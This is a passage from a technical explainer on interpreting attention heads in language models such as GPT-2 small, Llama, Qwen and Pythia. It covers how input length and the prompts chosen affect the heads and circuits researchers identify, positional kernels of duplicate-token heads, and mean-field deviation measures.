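Heads found at 32,000 tokens beat the all-heads method at every length. On the longer search inputs, their improvement is a little over two-thirds of that from heads found at the longer length. On chat histories, the two sets of heads perform about equally well, and for Qwen2.5-7B the heads found on shorter inputs are slightly better. Longer inputs therefore generally give a better set of heads, but shorter ones still identify many useful heads.

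An input of 32,000 tokens is still long, about the length of a short novel. The result supports reusing a list of heads on inputs two to four times as long. It gives little evidence about whether a list found on a 20-token prompt applies to a document, which may be a thousand times as long. Ranking documents by a head's attention also doesn't show that the model relies on that head to answer.

The study then compared the needle test with more realistic tasks as a way of finding heads. The search scores in this table are averages over a larger set of search tasks.

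| How the 16 heads were chosen | Llama-3.1-8B, search | Llama-3.1-8B, chat | Qwen2.5-7B, search | Qwen2.5-7B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying score, needle test | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| Question-based score, needle test | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| Question-based score, web questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| Question-based score, chat histories | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

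Selecting heads on realistic tasks gives better results, but most of the improvement comes from changing the score used to select them. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing the score while keeping the needle test raised the chat result by 9.0 points. Replacing the needle test with chat histories added another 3.5, though some of that may reflect the similarity between the chat data used to select heads and the chat data used to test them, since heads selected on web questions gained only 0.5. An artificial test can evidently identify useful heads if the score measures what they do on real tasks.

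The particular questions used to choose the heads matter less. Three separate samples of 128 web questions each gave a list of 64 heads, and any two lists had between 50 and 57 heads in common. Heads chosen on the chat histories also worked on claims about whole books. In Llama-3.1-8B, they ranked 97.0% of the relevant chapters near the top, slightly more than the 95.4% for all heads.

### Near and distant repeats

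Even a head with a well-established function may perform it differently over long distances. Researchers have studied GPT-2 small in detail on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the keys to", which should continue with "Anna". To choose the right name, the model has to detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Three duplicate-token heads in the first layer can help, because they attend from a word to an earlier occurrence of the same word. They are heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 are more active than 0.5 on such sentences.

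The heads differ in how distance affects their attention. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the vector of the token there, so a first-layer attention score splits approximately into a positional part and a content part:

$$a_{ij} \;\propto\; e^{\,s^{\text{pos}}_{ij}} \cdot e^{\,s^{\text{content}}_{ij}} .$$

The first factor, rescaled to sum to 1, is the head's positional kernel, the attention pattern the head would have if every token had the same content. The kernels of heads 0.1 and 0.10 decline with distance, so these heads give more weight to nearby repeats. The kernel of head 0.5 is almost flat.

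The next table uses two made-up heads to show how this difference can affect attention. One head's positional factor halves every 50 tokens, and the other's is constant. Both heads have a content factor of $e^6$, or about 403, for the repeated word and 1 for every other token. The calculation leaves out the attention a word gives to itself.

| Position of the earlier occurrence | Weight on it with a declining kernel | Weight on it with a flat kernel |
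|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens back, in a 10-token text | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50 tokens back, in a 1,000-token text | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 500 tokens back, in a 1,000-token text | 0.005 | 0.29 |

In the ten-token text, the two heads are indistinguishable. In the long text, the head with the declining kernel is much better than the flat-kernel head at finding a repeat 50 tokens back, but it puts almost no attention on one 500 tokens back, while the flat-kernel head still puts substantial attention there.

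A ranking based on the short sentences would put head 0.5 below the other two, although its kernel suits it best to distant repeats. It may, for example, mark repeats for later induction heads. Distance alone doesn't explain why head 0.5 is less active on the short sentences, since a gradual decline makes little difference over six tokens. "Duplicate-token head" correctly describes all three, but it omits how each head's attention declines with distance, which matters most in a long document.

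### Different circuits for the same task

Researchers usually explain how a model performs a whole task by identifying a circuit, a set of heads, MLPs and connections that can perform the task largely without the rest of the model. One of the best-known circuits comes from the sentences about two names. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites two reasons for caution about extending it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the circuit can fail on some quite ordinary inputs. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that these circuits fall into families depending on features of the sentence, such as the order of the names. A head could keep its general role across these families while carrying different internal signals.

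However, different circuits can perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task with 21-token prompts. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The study varied only how common the words were in the training data. It extracted 75 circuits from five models in the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

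In the largest model, circuits extracted using words of different frequencies had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.366 between their connections. Repeated extractions using words of the same frequency overlapped by only 0.385. Most of the variation therefore came from the extraction procedure, whose output varies among interchangeable connections. Circuits from separate extractions with the same word frequency were almost equally accurate on each other's test prompts.

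The study also tested connections that appeared in the circuit for only one word frequency. Adding them to the connections shared by all the circuits improved accuracy on other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as it did on their own frequency, depending on the model. If these connections performed a computation specific to rare or common words, most of the benefit should have been limited to those words.

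Sink heads, which attend to the start marker, were especially common among the connections that changed. The heads that do the copying were mostly the same in every condition. A list of heads from one set of prompts is therefore more reliable for heads with a recognizable function than for sink heads. If a sink head is missing from the list, that is weak evidence that it is idle, since another extraction might include it.

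The choice of words in a prompt can still affect how well a circuit works on other text. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. A researcher who writes simple prompts with everyday vocabulary could therefore find a circuit that lacks connections needed for other text. But on a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, the difference went the other way in four of the five models.

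All the copying prompts had the same length, and the verb prompts had only six tokens. The results therefore don't show whether these circuits work in long documents, but the same method could test this. A researcher could extract one circuit from short prompts and another from long ones, then test each at both lengths. If both worked at both lengths, a difference between their lists of heads would not be evidence of different mechanisms. The test can detect real differences, since the same procedure found circuits that differed in function as well as structure in small models trained to copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on a cue.

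### Comparing a head with its own average

Another way to judge a result from one prompt is to compare it with what the head usually does. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predict a head's output from its average behaviour and measure how far the actual output differs from that prediction.

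They first run the model on a large collection of text. For each pair of words $s$ and $t$, they calculate $W_{st}$, the average attention that the head gives from $s$ to $t$ when $t$ is in the context. They also calculate $\mu_t$, the average vector that the head would add to the residual stream if it attended only to $t$. For a context $X$ in which every word occurs once, the predicted output at $s$ is

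$$\hat z = \sum_{t \in X} \hat a_t\, \mu_t, \qquad \hat a_t = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}} .$$

The deviation is $1 - \cos(z, \hat z)$, where $z$ is the actual output. It is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the context is a start marker, "nine" and "pears", and the head is at "pears". Its average attention to these three is 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05, which rescales to 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. If their average vectors are (0.05, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the predicted output is about (0.10, 0.19). But the head's actual attention in this context is 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02. If the vectors equal their averages, the actual output is about (0.03, 0.88).

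The actual output is four times as long as the prediction, but the deviation is only about 0.10 because their directions are similar. A head can therefore become much more active with little deviation. A head with negligible output can also have a large deviation if that output points in an unusual direction, so output norms are still needed to tell whether a head adds anything.

The deviation measures how much a head's output depends on the particular context. The table gives the average deviation over all heads for four kinds of input, and how much the model's loss rose when Adler and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with predicted ones.

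| Input | Deviation in GPT-2 small | Increase in loss | Deviation in Gemma-2-2B | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens with a repeated sequence | 0.46 | 9.19 | 0.54 | 14.01 |
| Five examples of a task, such as giving opposites | 0.37 | 9.90 | 0.50 | 18.02 |
| Ordinary web text | 0.29 | 2.36 | 0.47 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens before any repeat | 0.29 | −0.82 | 0.41 | 2.00 |

Predicting tokens in short artificial prompts depends much more on context-specific computation than predicting tokens in ordinary text does. Researchers often use repeated random tokens to find induction heads because a model can predict the repeats only by copying. The resulting scores show that a head can copy, but they may greatly exaggerate how often it does so in ordinary text. Short prompts can also understate a head's role if they contain nothing that activates it.

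A head that behaves regularly can also differ from its average on a single prompt, so a high deviation there doesn't prove that the prompt triggered something unusual. A previous-token head puts nearly all its attention on one word in any given context. The prediction ignores word order and spreads the attention over all the words present, so it fits each context badly. These errors largely cancel when averaged over many contexts, and Adler and colleagues report that such a head has a low deviation across the whole collection.

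In their survey of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, three of the 20 heads with the highest deviation at this level attend to the start marker. Their attention patterns on a short prompt could make these three heads look idle, but Adler and colleagues find that they transfer information about position. When the same word occurs in different places, at least 90% of the variation in these heads' outputs lies in the directions that GPT-2 uses to encode position.

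The method could help separate the effects of length from those of content. Adding words to a context enlarges the denominator of $\hat a_t$, so the prediction already includes some dilution, and a researcher could look for changes beyond it. But Adler and colleagues calculated their averages on 512-token inputs. Predictions for a 10,000-token document would need averages from longer inputs, especially for heads whose attention depends on distance.

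### What one short prompt can establish

If zeroing a head changes the model's answer to a ten-word prompt, that head can affect the model's answers. Results on longer inputs cannot overturn this conclusion, because the causal mask keeps the head's output at those ten words the same in any text that begins with them. Text placed before the prompt can change the head's output, so the experiment doesn't show that the head will have an effect when the same words appear in the middle of a document. It also doesn't show how often the head has this effect, or whether this is its main function.

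A head that is inactive on a short prompt may still be active on other inputs, because the prompt may lack a trigger, a distant repeat or a question that requires looking something up. If a head is inactive on 300 randomly chosen short prompts, a researcher can be 95% confident that it is active on fewer than about 1% of such prompts. That estimate does not apply to long documents, which were not part of the sample.

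Showing that a head cannot act requires an argument that covers every possible input. The weights could provide one. The normalization that keeps attention scores bounded also limits the length of the vectors a head reads to some maximum $R$. If $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices, and neither step adds a constant, then

$$\lVert \text{output} \rVert \;\le\; R\,\sigma_{\max} ,$$

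where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which the two matrices together can lengthen a vector. The bound holds because the output is a weighted average of vectors that each obey it. If $R\,\sigma_{\max}$ is tiny compared with the residual stream, the head can add very little at any context length. If it is large, the head could still be idle on every text that anyone is likely to write.
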